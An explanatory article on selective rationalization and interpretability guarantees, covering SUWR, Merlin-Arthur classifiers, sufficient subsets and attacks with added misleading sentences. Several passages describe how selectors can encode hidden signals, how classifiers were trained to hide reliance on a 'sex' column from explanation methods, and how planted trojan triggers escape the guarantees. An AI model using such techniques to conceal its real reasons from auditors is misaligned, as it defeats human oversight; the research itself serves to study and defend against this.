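The selector cannot hide a feature again after reading it. In the café example, it could reveal the temperature and then decide whether to look at the sales of hot chocolate or iced tea, but the temperature would stay in the rationale. Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR consistently learned to reveal the switch feature first on the artificial datasets. Unlike an ordinary highlight, the order of the steps also shows the user which evidence led the selector to look for more.

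On the three datasets with a switch, SUWR selected the switch every time and found 97.4% to 99.6% of the relevant features. The researchers measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. SUWR scored 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, close to the 0.818, 0.823 and 0.902 of a predictor that received exactly the relevant features. REAL-X scored 0.748, 0.774 and 0.842. The researchers suspect that leakage gives a model more ways to overfit. That would explain why leakage helped the other methods in the first test, where they had all the possible data, but not on new examples.

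These comparisons depend heavily on how each team sets up the competing methods. On the first of the three datasets, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections in the tests by Jethani and colleagues, 15% in those for Hide&Seek, and 41.9% in those by Oosterhuis and colleagues. SUWR's figure was 20.0%. The claim that SUWR performs better than REAL-X depends on these comparisons, but the proof that SUWR has no leakage does not.

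The proof requires the selector to make its first choice without reading the input. Suppose the selector must show exactly one of two features, and every combination of their values is possible. The probability of showing each feature may depend only on that feature's own value, and the two probabilities must add up to one. If the first probability changed with its feature's value while the second feature stayed the same, the total would no longer be one. Both probabilities must therefore be constant, so the selector chooses without reading either feature.

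Starting blind is tolerable in a table where one column always holds the temperature. But the third word might be "lovely" in one beer review and "the" in another, so a blind selector has no good reason to start with it. The selector would have to search for the useful phrase, and every word it read along the way would become part of the rationale. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on numbers and small images, where positions have a more stable meaning. On pictures of clothing, SUWR with six small patches was more accurate than a method that uses the same ten patches for every picture. The researchers acknowledge that larger inputs would need more steps and more computing.

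### Adding an opponent during training

For text, researchers have more often kept the standard selector and trained another network against it. Yu and colleagues called the problem degeneration in 2019. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the predictor is powerful enough to recognise any trivial pattern that distinguishes one class's rationales from another's, so the selector may pass on such patterns instead of real evidence.

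The 2019 remedy adds a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector leaves out. The selector learns to make this predictor fail, as Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) explain in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. If the selector keeps only "Pours", the complement predictor can recognise a positive review from the leftover phrase *lovely ruby red*. The selector can prevent this by moving the phrase into the rationale.

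This pushes the selector to show the evidence, but it does not control when the selector decides. The selector could classify the review first and then collect all the phrases that support its decision. The remedy also conflicts with the length limit, because a short rationale cannot fit all the evidence from a review that praises a beer's colour six times. Liu and colleagues say that methods of this kind sometimes still fail.

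#### An attacker that looks for false clues

Liu and colleagues' method targets correlations that the selector creates, such as the one between full stops and praise. Causal methods, such as invariant rationalization (Chang and colleagues, 2020), address only misleading correlations that already exist in the data.

The method adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for text the predictor will label wrongly, such as full stops in negative reviews. Training then teaches the predictor to give both labels equal probability for whatever the attacker extracts, using the loss

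−½ log p(positive) − ½ log p(negative)

This loss is 0.92 if the predictor gives the full stop an 80% probability of "positive", and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 at 50%. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two parts, so the attacker keeps searching for new false clues as the predictor unlearns old ones.

The attacker may also find real evidence, since a negative review can contain praise. Suppose *lovely ruby red* reaches the predictor equally often from the selector in positive reviews and from the attacker in negative ones. The target is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the predictor's best output is 0.75, which still gives the right label. Liu and colleagues assume that genuine praise appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, and prove that the best output is then at least 0.75. The model's confidence becomes less useful, because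 training deliberately pulls it towards 50%.

The table shows gold-rationale F1 for the standard design with and without the attacker, when the selector keeps about 10% of the text:

| Reviews | Standard design | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
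| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

With 20% or 30% of the beer reviews, the gains were between 0.9 and 7.6 points. The attacker also improved FR, an existing method in which the selector and predictor share an encoder, in every text setting the researchers tried. They used one random seed for all these experiments and argue that so many consistent gains are unlikely to be chance. The agreement across datasets supports that argument, but it is weak evidence of the size of any single gain. They ran five seeds only on graph data, where the gains for the standard design were 3.6 and 1.4 points and the scores varied between runs by about as much.

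The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence about false clues. On beer reviews, it was high against the standard design and fell to around 50% after the predictor was trained against the attacker. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the predictor had stopped using trivial patterns. But the predictor had learned to resist this kind of attacker, so a different test might still find patterns it relies on. The F1 scores can't rule this out, because they measure plausibility.

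### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify design removes the selector's influence on the label by running the predictor first. The predictor reads the full text x and outputs a label ŷ = p(x). The selector then chooses a rationale h, and the predictor runs again on the rationale alone. The rationale is acceptable only if p(h⊙x) = ŷ.

Because the label comes from the full text, producing a rationale cannot make the model less accurate. The user also knows that the model selected the rationale after predicting the label, and that the rationale is enough for this predictor to give the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg associate these claims with evidence rather than a summary. However, because the predictor reads the full text, the design no longer guarantees that unselected words did not affect the prediction.

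The selector can no longer cause the decision, but a rationale can pass the check without being the evidence that did. Suppose the predictor labels the film review negative because of "Iran", and the selector shows "disappointed". If the predictor also outputs "negative" for "disappointed" alone, the rationale passes. The user would be misled in the same way as before, although the predictor now makes the hidden decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors become impossible, but they acknowledge that the rationale need not include all the evidence the predictor used. This makes their conclusion hard to defend in any sense that would matter to a user.

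The default class, which Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list as a Trojan explanation, also survives. The predictor has to output some label even for a completely blank text. If that label is "positive", an empty rationale passes the check for every review that the model calls positive. A position code is less likely because of how their predictor is trained, not because of the reversed order. It is trained on randomly highlighted texts as well as full ones, so, like REAL-X's predictor, it has no selector's code to learn.

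Passing the check can be easy in other cases too. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2018 experiment in which Feng and colleagues removed words from a text step by step and found that surprisingly few of them could still support the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this as a success for debugging because it exposed strange behaviour in the model. But for a user who wants to know why the model made a decision, it means that many different fragments may pass, including some that make no sense.

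#### Asking why one label and not another

To narrow the choice, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a contrast. The user names a label ĉ that they expected instead of the model's label c, and marks text h that they think supports it. If the predictor does not output ĉ for that text, the user learns that it reads the evidence differently. If it does, the program searches for the smallest addition that changes the label back to c:

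minimise |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and p((h + h_Δ)⊙x) = c

In one example, the model classified a news story about a software fault in Siemens phones as science and technology, but the correct topic was business. When given only the body of the story, without the headline, it chose business. Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed its answer. A developer could use this to investigate why the headline had so much influence.

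This procedure is more informative than a single passing rationale because it identifies a change that alters the predictor's output. Its result still describes how the predictor behaves on parts of the text, which may differ from how it processed the whole. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the procedure with selected errors from one news dataset and do not measure how often it helps people.

### Optimising a mask for one text at a time

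Brinner and Zarrieß also explain a decision that a classifier has already made, but their method, MaRC, has no trained selector. It takes an ordinary classifier and uses gradient descent to find a separate mask for each text. Every word gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the program mixes the text x with a sequence b of padding tokens, which the classifier has learned to treat as uninformative:

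- Rationale: x̃ = w·x + (1 − w)·b
- Remainder: x̃ᶜ = (1 − w)·x + w·b

The program searches for word weights that make the chosen label likely from the rationale and unlikely from the remainder. This applies the idea behind the complement predictor without training a second predictor. A penalty on the average weight keeps the rationale short. Each word's setting also influences its neighbours' weights, and another penalty favours a wider spread of this influence, so the search favours whole phrases. The classifier stays fixed during the search, so it cannot learn a code from the masks.

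The search can still exploit the classifier's odd outputs on partly masked text, which is unlike the text it was trained on. Brinner and Zarrieß note that optimising an input this way often produces strange results, and they add random noise to make this less likely. As with predict-select-verify, a mask that reproduces the label does not necessarily mark the words that led the classifier to that label from the full text.

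On film reviews, MaRC had a token-level F1 of 0.473 against human-marked rationales, compared with 0.436 for the best of the other explanation methods. Its comprehensiveness was 0.518, and 0.304 when the researchers removed the term for the remainder. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the output changes, had a comprehensiveness of 0.728 but agreed less with human rationales. MaRC's search and the comprehensiveness test both replace words with padding tokens, so MaRC scores well partly because it optimises for nearly the same thing the test measures. The search also runs the classifier hundreds of times, and can take two to three minutes to produce a single rationale for a BERT model.

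## Which stronger guarantees can be proved?

SUWR's selector is proved to send no hidden signal, but it has to start without reading the text. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lets the selector see both the whole input and the correct label. It proves that the selected features must still be informative about the label, provided that a rival selector rarely gets the predictor to give a wrong answer and that some assumptions about the data hold.

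### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The name comes from the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover sends evidence to a verifier. Arthur is the predictor, and Merlin and Morgana are selectors. Training rewards Merlin for selections that lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana for selections that lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur receives one selection at a time, without being told which selector sent it, and can answer "don't know". After training, only Merlin and Arthur are needed to classify an input.

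Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and that sea and sky are equally common in both. Without Morgana, Merlin can send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur then gets every picture right, even though neither sea nor sky is itself evidence of the class. But boat pictures also contain sky, so Morgana can send that sky and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur can avoid these errors by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, which makes Merlin's old selections useless too. To get correct answers again, Merlin has to send something that appears in only one class, such as part of the boat.

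The code that keeps the first word of a positive review and the second word of a negative one fails for the same reason, because Morgana can send the second word of a positive review.

Arthur's training loss combines the two kinds of selection:

(1 − γ) × (loss on Merlin's selection) + γ × (loss on Morgana's selection)

The loss on Merlin's selection is the negative logarithm of the probability that Arthur gives the correct class. The loss on Morgana's is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct class and "don't know". If Morgana sends sky from a boat picture and Arthur gives "island" a probability of 0.7, "boat" 0.1 and "don't know" 0.2, the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. If Arthur then moves all but 0.1 of the probability on "island" to "don't know", the loss falls to 0.11. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5, so that resisting Morgana counts for more than agreeing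 with Merlin. Liu and colleagues' attacker has a similar role, but their predictor has no "don't know" answer and learns to output 50% instead.

### What the guarantee measures

A developer can measure how well the game has gone on a labelled test set:

- **Completeness** is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selection.
- **Soundness** is the share of inputs for which Morgana fails to get the wrong class from Arthur. An answer of "don't know" counts as a failure for Morgana.

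The guarantee concerns average precision. The precision of a selected feature is the share of all inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the original input. This includes inputs where Merlin would not have selected the feature. Average precision is the mean precision over all of Merlin's selections.

The word "disappointed" in the film reviews shows why it matters to count every input that contains a word, not just those in which the selector showed it. The reviews in which the selector showed "disappointed" were 90% negative, but only 60% of all the reviews containing it were negative, so its precision for negative reviews is 0.6. Morgana could exploit this gap by sending the word from positive reviews.

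Average precision sets a lower limit on the information that the selected features carry about the class:

average information ≥ H(class) − H_b(average precision)

H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before any selection, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty when one of two answers has probability p. For an average precision of 0.95, H_b is 0.286, so the features carry at least 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits about the class. For an average precision of 0.6, the lower bound is only 0.029 bits.

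A high average precision limits how many individual selections can be poor. If the average is 0.95, at least three quarters of Merlin's selections have a precision of 0.8 or more. If more than a quarter were below 0.8, the average would be below 0.95 even if all the others had a precision of 1.

Precision can rarely be measured directly. The phrase *lovely ruby red*, in the same position, may occur in only one review in the test set, which is too few to estimate what share of reviews with that phrase belong to each class. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on precision from completeness and soundness.

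### The theorem for a perfect Morgana

Theorem 2.7 assumes that Morgana always finds a misleading selection if one exists. An input counts as a failure if Arthur does not classify it correctly from Merlin's selection, or if Morgana's selection leads Arthur to the wrong class. For a given Merlin, let ε be the lowest failure rate that any Arthur can achieve. The theorem states that there is a set of inputs, making up at most a share ε of the dataset, whose removal leaves a dataset on which Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1.

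The proof removes every input on which the best Arthur fails. After that, no two remaining inputs from different classes can both contain the feature that Merlin selects for the first. Suppose two did. Arthur must answer that feature with the first input's class, because otherwise he would fail on the first input and it would have been removed. But Morgana could then send the same feature from the second input and get the wrong class, so the second input would have been removed.

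It would be simpler to have a limit for the whole dataset, such as a precision of at least 1 − ε. Wäldchen and colleagues show with an example of 14 pictures that this does not follow:

| | Class A: one fish or many fruit | Class B: one fruit or many fish |
|---|---|---|
| Six pictures | A different fish in each | A different fruit in each |
| One picture | All six fruit | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This fails only on the two crowded pictures out of 14, a failure rate of 1/7. But each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the class. Without the two crowded pictures, fish appear only in class A and fruit only in class B, as the theorem guarantees.

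Wäldchen and colleagues call the cause asymmetric feature correlation, which occurs when a set of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other. Merlin can use these features to signal the class in which they are spread out, while Morgana can exploit them only in the few inputs where they are concentrated.

A ratio measures the effect for a feature z from a set F. Among inputs that contain something from F, it is the share in the other class that contain z, divided by the share in Merlin's class that do. Only one picture in class B contains any fish, and it contains all of them, so the share for any particular fish is 1. In class A the share is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. The constant κ extends this to a whole dataset. For a given class and set F, the ratio for the worst feature in each relevant input is averaged over the class, and κ is the highest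 such average across all classes and sets F. For the fish and fruit, κ is 6.

### The theorem for an imperfect Morgana

With a table of 14 columns, Morgana can try all 3,432 selections of seven columns. A text usually has far too many possible selections to try them all, so Morgana has to use a search that may miss some.

Theorem 2.11 allows for this with a relative success rate, α, calculated on inputs that contain a feature Merlin successfully uses to signal a class. α is the rate at which Morgana convinces Arthur of that class when it is wrong, divided by the rate at which Merlin does so when it is right, taking the class with the lower ratio. Morgana does not have to be perfect, but must find such features about as reliably as Merlin does.

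Let ε_c be the share of inputs that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's selection, and ε_s the share for which Morgana gets the wrong class, each taken from the class where it is higher. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. Then

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

For equally common classes and error rates of 5% each, the formula gives these limits:

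| κ | α | Precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.01 bits |

Every row has the same completeness and soundness, so good test results guarantee little unless κ and α are known. Wäldchen and colleagues assume both constants are moderate, but acknowledge that they cannot currently confirm this for κ on a given dataset.

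Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is never larger than the number of possible features in an input. If the features are passages of ten adjacent tokens, a 100-token text has 91 of them. With κ = 91 and the same error rates, the lower bound on precision falls to 0.12, which is useless because a coin toss would give 0.5. A guarantee for text therefore needs another reason to think κ is small. They conjecture that harmful sets of features, where they exist, are usually too hard for Merlin to find.

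A low α can be just as damaging. In another of their examples, the pictures in one class have a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Merlin shows all of those pixels, which is easy because these pictures have no other non-zero pixels. Each picture has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others, so the pixels are uninformative. To show this, Morgana would have to find a group of pixels with exactly the right sum, a problem with no known efficient solution.

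### Tests on digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the limit with measured precision on two pairs of MNIST digits (2 and 4, 6 and 9). Small features recur in these images, so they could count how many images of each digit contained a feature's exact pixels. One feature selected for a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one selected for a 2 appeared in 16, all of them 2s.

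The calculated limit stayed below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could select many pixels, but far too low when he could select very few. This was partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, and the formula uses the class with the worse completeness. The results are consistent with the assumption that κ and α are moderate, but they test it on only two pairs of digits.

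The researchers also trained Merlin and Arthur on five digits without Morgana. Classification errors stayed low even when the selected pixels carried little information, so Merlin's choice of pixels must have encoded the rest of the information Arthur used. With Morgana, this contribution fell to about zero, and errors rose for small selections.

In one version of these experiments, Merlin is a search that looks for the pixels most likely to make Arthur give the correct class. The search needs the correct label, so this version can explain past decisions but cannot label a new image. Another version uses a trained network as Merlin.

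The test against deliberate manipulation used census records. Merlin could send only one column, and the goal was to accept men and reject women, as a biased employer might. The researchers penalized Merlin for showing the "sex" column, to see whether Merlin and Arthur could discriminate while hiding it.

| Weight on Morgana (γ) | Penalty for showing sex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Merlin shows sex |
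| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin hides sex and signals it by showing education for men and working hours for women |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin shows sex despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hides sex, and completeness falls to 45% |

When soundness was at least 90%, the system could discriminate or hide the reason, but not both. The same team trained ordinary classifiers to hide the "sex" column from six post-hoc explanation methods. In each case, accuracy stayed above 98% while the explanation gave the column little weight.

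The researchers had removed the columns for marital status and relationship because they reveal a person's sex. When the researchers put them back, Merlin avoided the "sex" column and still reached 71% completeness, mostly by showing "relationship". The relationship column really is informative, so this result is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem does not establish whether an employer should be allowed to use that column.

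### Why other adversarial designs lack such a bound

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang et al., 2019) had introduced a game of this kind. Each class has its own predictor, helpful selector and misleading selector, and the predictor accepts or rejects the evidence for that class. Training was stable on large text datasets, and the paper showed that the selectors' best strategy is to choose informative features.

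According to Wäldchen and colleagues, that result assumes that features occur independently and that a selector picks one feature at a time without seeing its context. Neither assumption suits text, where "not" changes the meaning of the word that follows, and Chang and colleagues dropped the restriction on context in their experiments. Their result also describes players that have reached the best strategy, and doesn't quantify how informative the features are when training stops short of it. The Merlin-Arthur theorem covers dependent features and imperfect players, but it relies on the two unknown constants.

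Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether two other designs could support a similar limit. One was debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues in 2018, in which the judge receives both sides' evidence together. The counterexample to debate uses pairs of numbers. One class contains (3, 4), and the other contains (3, 2) and (5, 4). Merlin always sends the smaller number, and Arthur chooses the pair with the largest sum that fits everything he received. For (3, 4), Merlin sends the 3, which also fits (3, 2), and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4) because its sum is larger. If Morgana adds the 4, only (3, 4) fits. Arthur is right either way, even though a 3 in first place is equally common in both classes and so doesn't indicate the class by itself. In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur would receive Morgana's 4 alone and wrongly choose (5, 4).

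The other design is the complement predictor of Yu and colleagues, which tries to find the label in the unselected words. Four short reviews can show the kind of failure that Wäldchen and colleagues describe:

| Review | Class | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was very good | Positive | good | The film was very |
| The film was very bad | Negative | bad | The film was very |
| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | film was not |
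| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | film was not |

The predictor can label every review correctly by treating "The" as a sign of negation. The complement predictor can do no better than chance, because each leftover occurs once in each class. But each selection fits one review of each class, so its precision is 0.5. Morgana would break this code by sending "good" from the third review without "The". Wäldchen and colleagues do not claim that such codes are likely in practice, but they note that words in text are especially likely to reverse each other's meaning.

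### From pixels to concepts

The Merlin-Arthur experiments used small images and tables. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to larger images and many classes. A pretrained network first turns each image into a list of concept scores, such as how well it matches the word "mug". Merlin and Morgana then select concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, the concepts come from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and each selection keeps 32 of about 10,000 concepts.

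The table gives percentage completeness for this method, for a Merlin-Arthur classifier that selects pixels, and for an ordinary network that receives the full picture.

| Dataset | Pixels | Concepts | Full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.1 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 | 75.4 | 65.8 |

Both Merlin-Arthur methods had soundness above 96% on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the pixel method reached this level while classifying only 15.3% of pictures correctly, because Arthur can avoid wrong answers by saying "don't know". High soundness therefore means little without high completeness. The gains over the full-picture network do not come from the game alone, since CLIP had already been trained on captioned pictures.

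Moving to concepts means a user can conclude less about the picture. Arthur receives only the selected scores, but CLIP computes each score from the whole picture. A score for "mug" can therefore contain information about the background, just as the encoding of a selected word can contain information about a dropped one.

Turan and colleagues apply the theorem to one class at a time, treating all the others as a single opposing class. They do not calculate the resulting limits because they cannot estimate precision when two photographs almost never have exactly the same 32 scores. They also do not estimate κ or α, and their soundness figures hold only against the Morgana they trained. They describe the theory as motivating the method, not certifying its results. They leave text, among other applications, for future work.

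Their tests on artificial scenes show the effect of a misleading correlation in the training pictures, such as grey cubes that appear mainly with one class. When every training picture had this flaw, accuracy on clean pictures from one dataset fell by 5.2 points, compared with 3.7 for a similar network trained without the game. When 5% of the training pictures were clean, the drops were 0.7 and 2.3 points, respectively. Morgana can exploit a correlation that Merlin creates but cannot expose one that holds throughout the training data.

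### Subsets that fix the prediction

A limit on information still allows text outside the selection to affect the label. A sufficient subset, also called a sufficient reason, is a selection that determines the prediction regardless of the other features. If this requirement were applied to a complete select-then-predict model, it would cover the selector as well as the predictor. In the film review about Iran, "disappointed" is not a sufficient subset, because changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" changes the label.

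"Whatever the other features are" can have several meanings. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three. In each, the selected features keep their values and the predicted class has to stay the same:

- **Baseline:** the other features take one fixed set of values, such as a mask token in place of every unselected word.
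- **Probabilistic:** the other features take random values, and the prediction must survive with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
- **Robust:** the other features can take any values within a set distance of the original ones.

Only the robust version covers every case in its range, and the range may be small. For images, Bassan and colleagues let each unselected pixel change by at most 0.12.

The whole input is always sufficient, so what matters is how small a sufficient subset can be. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one for a given network and input is NP-complete for the baseline version, so no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The other two versions are in classes of problems that researchers consider harder still. For the robust version, even checking whether a single subset is sufficient can be hard.

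Even approximating the smallest subset is hard in the worst case. For n features and any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee a baseline or probabilistic subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest. When ε is small, such a guarantee would be barely better than returning the whole input, which is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty subset. For the robust version, the factor is n^(1/2−ε), or nearly 100 for an input with 10,000 features. These results concern the hardest cases, and a heuristic may do well on ordinary ones.

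Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a subset of features along with its prediction. The network reads the full input and scores each feature between 0 and 1, and the subset contains the features that score at least 0.5. The program then replaces the other features and runs the network again. The training loss is the sum of three terms: the error of the original prediction, the disagreement between the two predictions, and a penalty on the scores that keeps the subset small. For robust subsets, the program looks for the replacement values most likely to change the prediction.

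| Task | Replacement | Share selected | Prediction unchanged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Robust | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Robust | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | Robust | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | Mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Mask token | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
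| SNLI sentence pairs | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The percentages of unchanged predictions are test results, so they do not prove that any particular subset is sufficient. The test for a robust subset is an attack on the unselected pixels, which can fail even when some values of those pixels would change the label.

The method's main advantage is speed. On the film reviews, it took about a thousandth of a second per explanation, compared with 14.9 seconds for SIS, an older search method. With the mask token, SIS was nearly as faithful (97.9%) and selected less text (22.6%). On sentence pairs, SIS selected 12.7% of the text, but the prediction stayed the same in only 49.3% of cases.

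The random-word results on text need caution because the models may have selected many of the words arbitrarily. In a digit experiment, Bassan and colleagues found that when the size penalty is close to zero, the network settles on an arbitrary half of the input, because its scores start out near the threshold. The text models selected 49.7% and 53.7% of their input, which is close to half, though they may still have learned which words matter.

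### The selector's reasons and unfamiliar inputs

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require commercial classifiers to have high completeness and soundness, with an auditor supplying Morgana. They argue that if Arthur is sound, the selected features are "verifiably the basis of the hiring decisions". This holds for Arthur's part of the decision if the auditor's Morgana is strong enough. It does not extend to Merlin's part, because the theorem allows Merlin to use any strategy.

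Suppose "undrinkable" occurs almost only in negative beer reviews. Merlin could classify a review as negative because of the brewery's name and then select "undrinkable". The word has high precision, Arthur responds to it correctly, and Morgana cannot misuse it. Unlike with "disappointed", the user gets real evidence for the label, but does not learn that the brewery's name determined what Merlin looked for.

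If a subset of a review's words is sufficient to fix the whole model's label, editing the brewery's name outside that subset cannot change the label. That would not explain why the subset was chosen. If the review also contains "disgusting", that word and the one in the subset might each be sufficient alone, so showing one of them does not establish that the network relied on it.

Both kinds of evidence also depend on the inputs used for testing. With 1,000 test inputs, the sampling correction that Wäldchen and colleagues derive adds about 0.047 to each error rate at 95% confidence. In the most favourable row of the table for Theorem 2.11, this lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.90 to 0.81. A further correction depends on how far the test data differ from real use, which cannot be measured from the test data alone. For instance, in one well-known photo collection water is a strong sign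 of a boat, but in the wider world it is not. The researchers prove that a feature Merlin selects is probably either informative or misrepresented in the test data, so an odd selection can alert a developer to such a bias.

An input that contains a planted trojan's trigger is a more extreme case. Triggers do not appear in the theorems, so what follows is an inference from their terms. A trigger that never occurs in the test data does not affect measured completeness or soundness. Morgana cannot find it either, because Morgana only selects features already in an input. The resulting bound on precision is an average over ordinary inputs and guarantees nothing about a review to which an attacker has added the trigger.

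Random replacement is also unlikely to find the trigger. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so replacing 100 words at random would produce a particular one-token trigger about 0.3% of the time. A subset could therefore meet a 95% standard even if that token always changed the label. A subset that guaranteed the same prediction whatever the other words were would rule out a trigger among them, but proving this for a large network is the kind of problem the hardness results cover.

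## What happens when hostile text is added to the input?

Someone who cannot change a model's training may still control part of the text it labels. A seller can add a sentence to a product page, and anyone can edit an encyclopedia article that a fact-checking program uses. Select-then-predict models seem well suited to resisting such additions, because the predictor never receives text that the selector leaves out.

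Suppose an attacker adds *The tea looks horrible.* to the end of the ruby beer review. An ordinary classifier processes the whole text, including "horrible", and may change its label. If the selector still keeps only *lovely ruby red*, the predictor receives the same three words and should again output "positive". The exact guarantee does not cover this case because the addition makes the text longer, but a predictor that relies only on the selected words should be unaffected.

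The effect of hostile text depends on the selector, which processes the added text even when it leaves that text out of the rationale. The selector can include the added text in the rationale, or exclude it but still keep different words from the original input because of it.

### Adding a misleading sentence

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on five tasks. They inserted one sentence at the start or end of each test text without changing the correct answer. Random words and random Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's score by about one or two points, while sentences written to mislead lowered scores much more.

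For fact-checking, the researchers altered the claim and added the result to the input, so "Jennifer Lopez was married" became "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, they added that the Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago. They added a complaint about something irrelevant, such as tea or a car, to positive reviews, and a compliment to negative ones.

They compared a full-text classifier with two select-then-predict models, all built on BERT. VIB trains its selector with Gumbel-Softmax and, when making predictions, keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring words or sentences. SPECTRA computes its mask without randomness, by solving an optimisation problem that limits how much text it keeps. One version of VIB also learned from human-marked rationales where these existed. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, averaged over the two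 positions. For SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage, the score is F1.

| Task and share of text kept | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER), 40% | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC), 20% | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Finding an answer (SQuAD), 70% | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
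| Beer appearance, 10% | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | – |
| Hotel cleanliness, 15% | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | – |

Scores for VIB and SPECTRA fell less than the full-text model's on every task except hotel reviews, and Chen and colleagues conclude that selection shows promise as a protection. But a smaller drop did not always mean a higher score under attack. The two models ended within a point of the full-text model on MultiRC, where they had started lower, and below it on SQuAD. VIB clearly beat the full-text model under attack only on fact-checking and beer reviews, and SPECTRA only on beer reviews.

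Under attack, the full-text model scored below 68.9% on beer reviews, which is what a program would score by always giving the more common label. Both select-then-predict models stayed near 90%. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

### When the selector lets the sentence in

On fact-checking, the team also checked what VIB had selected when the misleading sentence came first:

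| What the rationale contained | Share of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-marked evidence without the added sentence | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| The added sentence without the marked evidence | 22% | 73.6% |

The selector kept the added sentence in 56% of cases. Random selection would have kept it in about 40%, since that is the share of sentences VIB keeps. This is understandable, because the added sentence is modelled on the claim and so looks relevant to it. Accuracy was highest when the selector kept the evidence and left out the added sentence. However, the four groups, defined by whether the selector kept each of these, contain different examples, and some may have been easier to label.

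The amount of text a model keeps also matters. On SQuAD, the selector has to keep 70% of the sentences, so it has little room to leave anything out. The position of the added sentence also made a large difference on SQuAD, where VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suspect that the selectors learned from the training data to favor certain positions.

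#### The filthy car

The hotel failure has a more specific cause. The selector had learned to pick out words about cleanliness, regardless of what they described. The models judged cleanliness, and the attack used sentences such as "My car is dirty." VIB selected "dirty" or "clean" from these sentences 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". On beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

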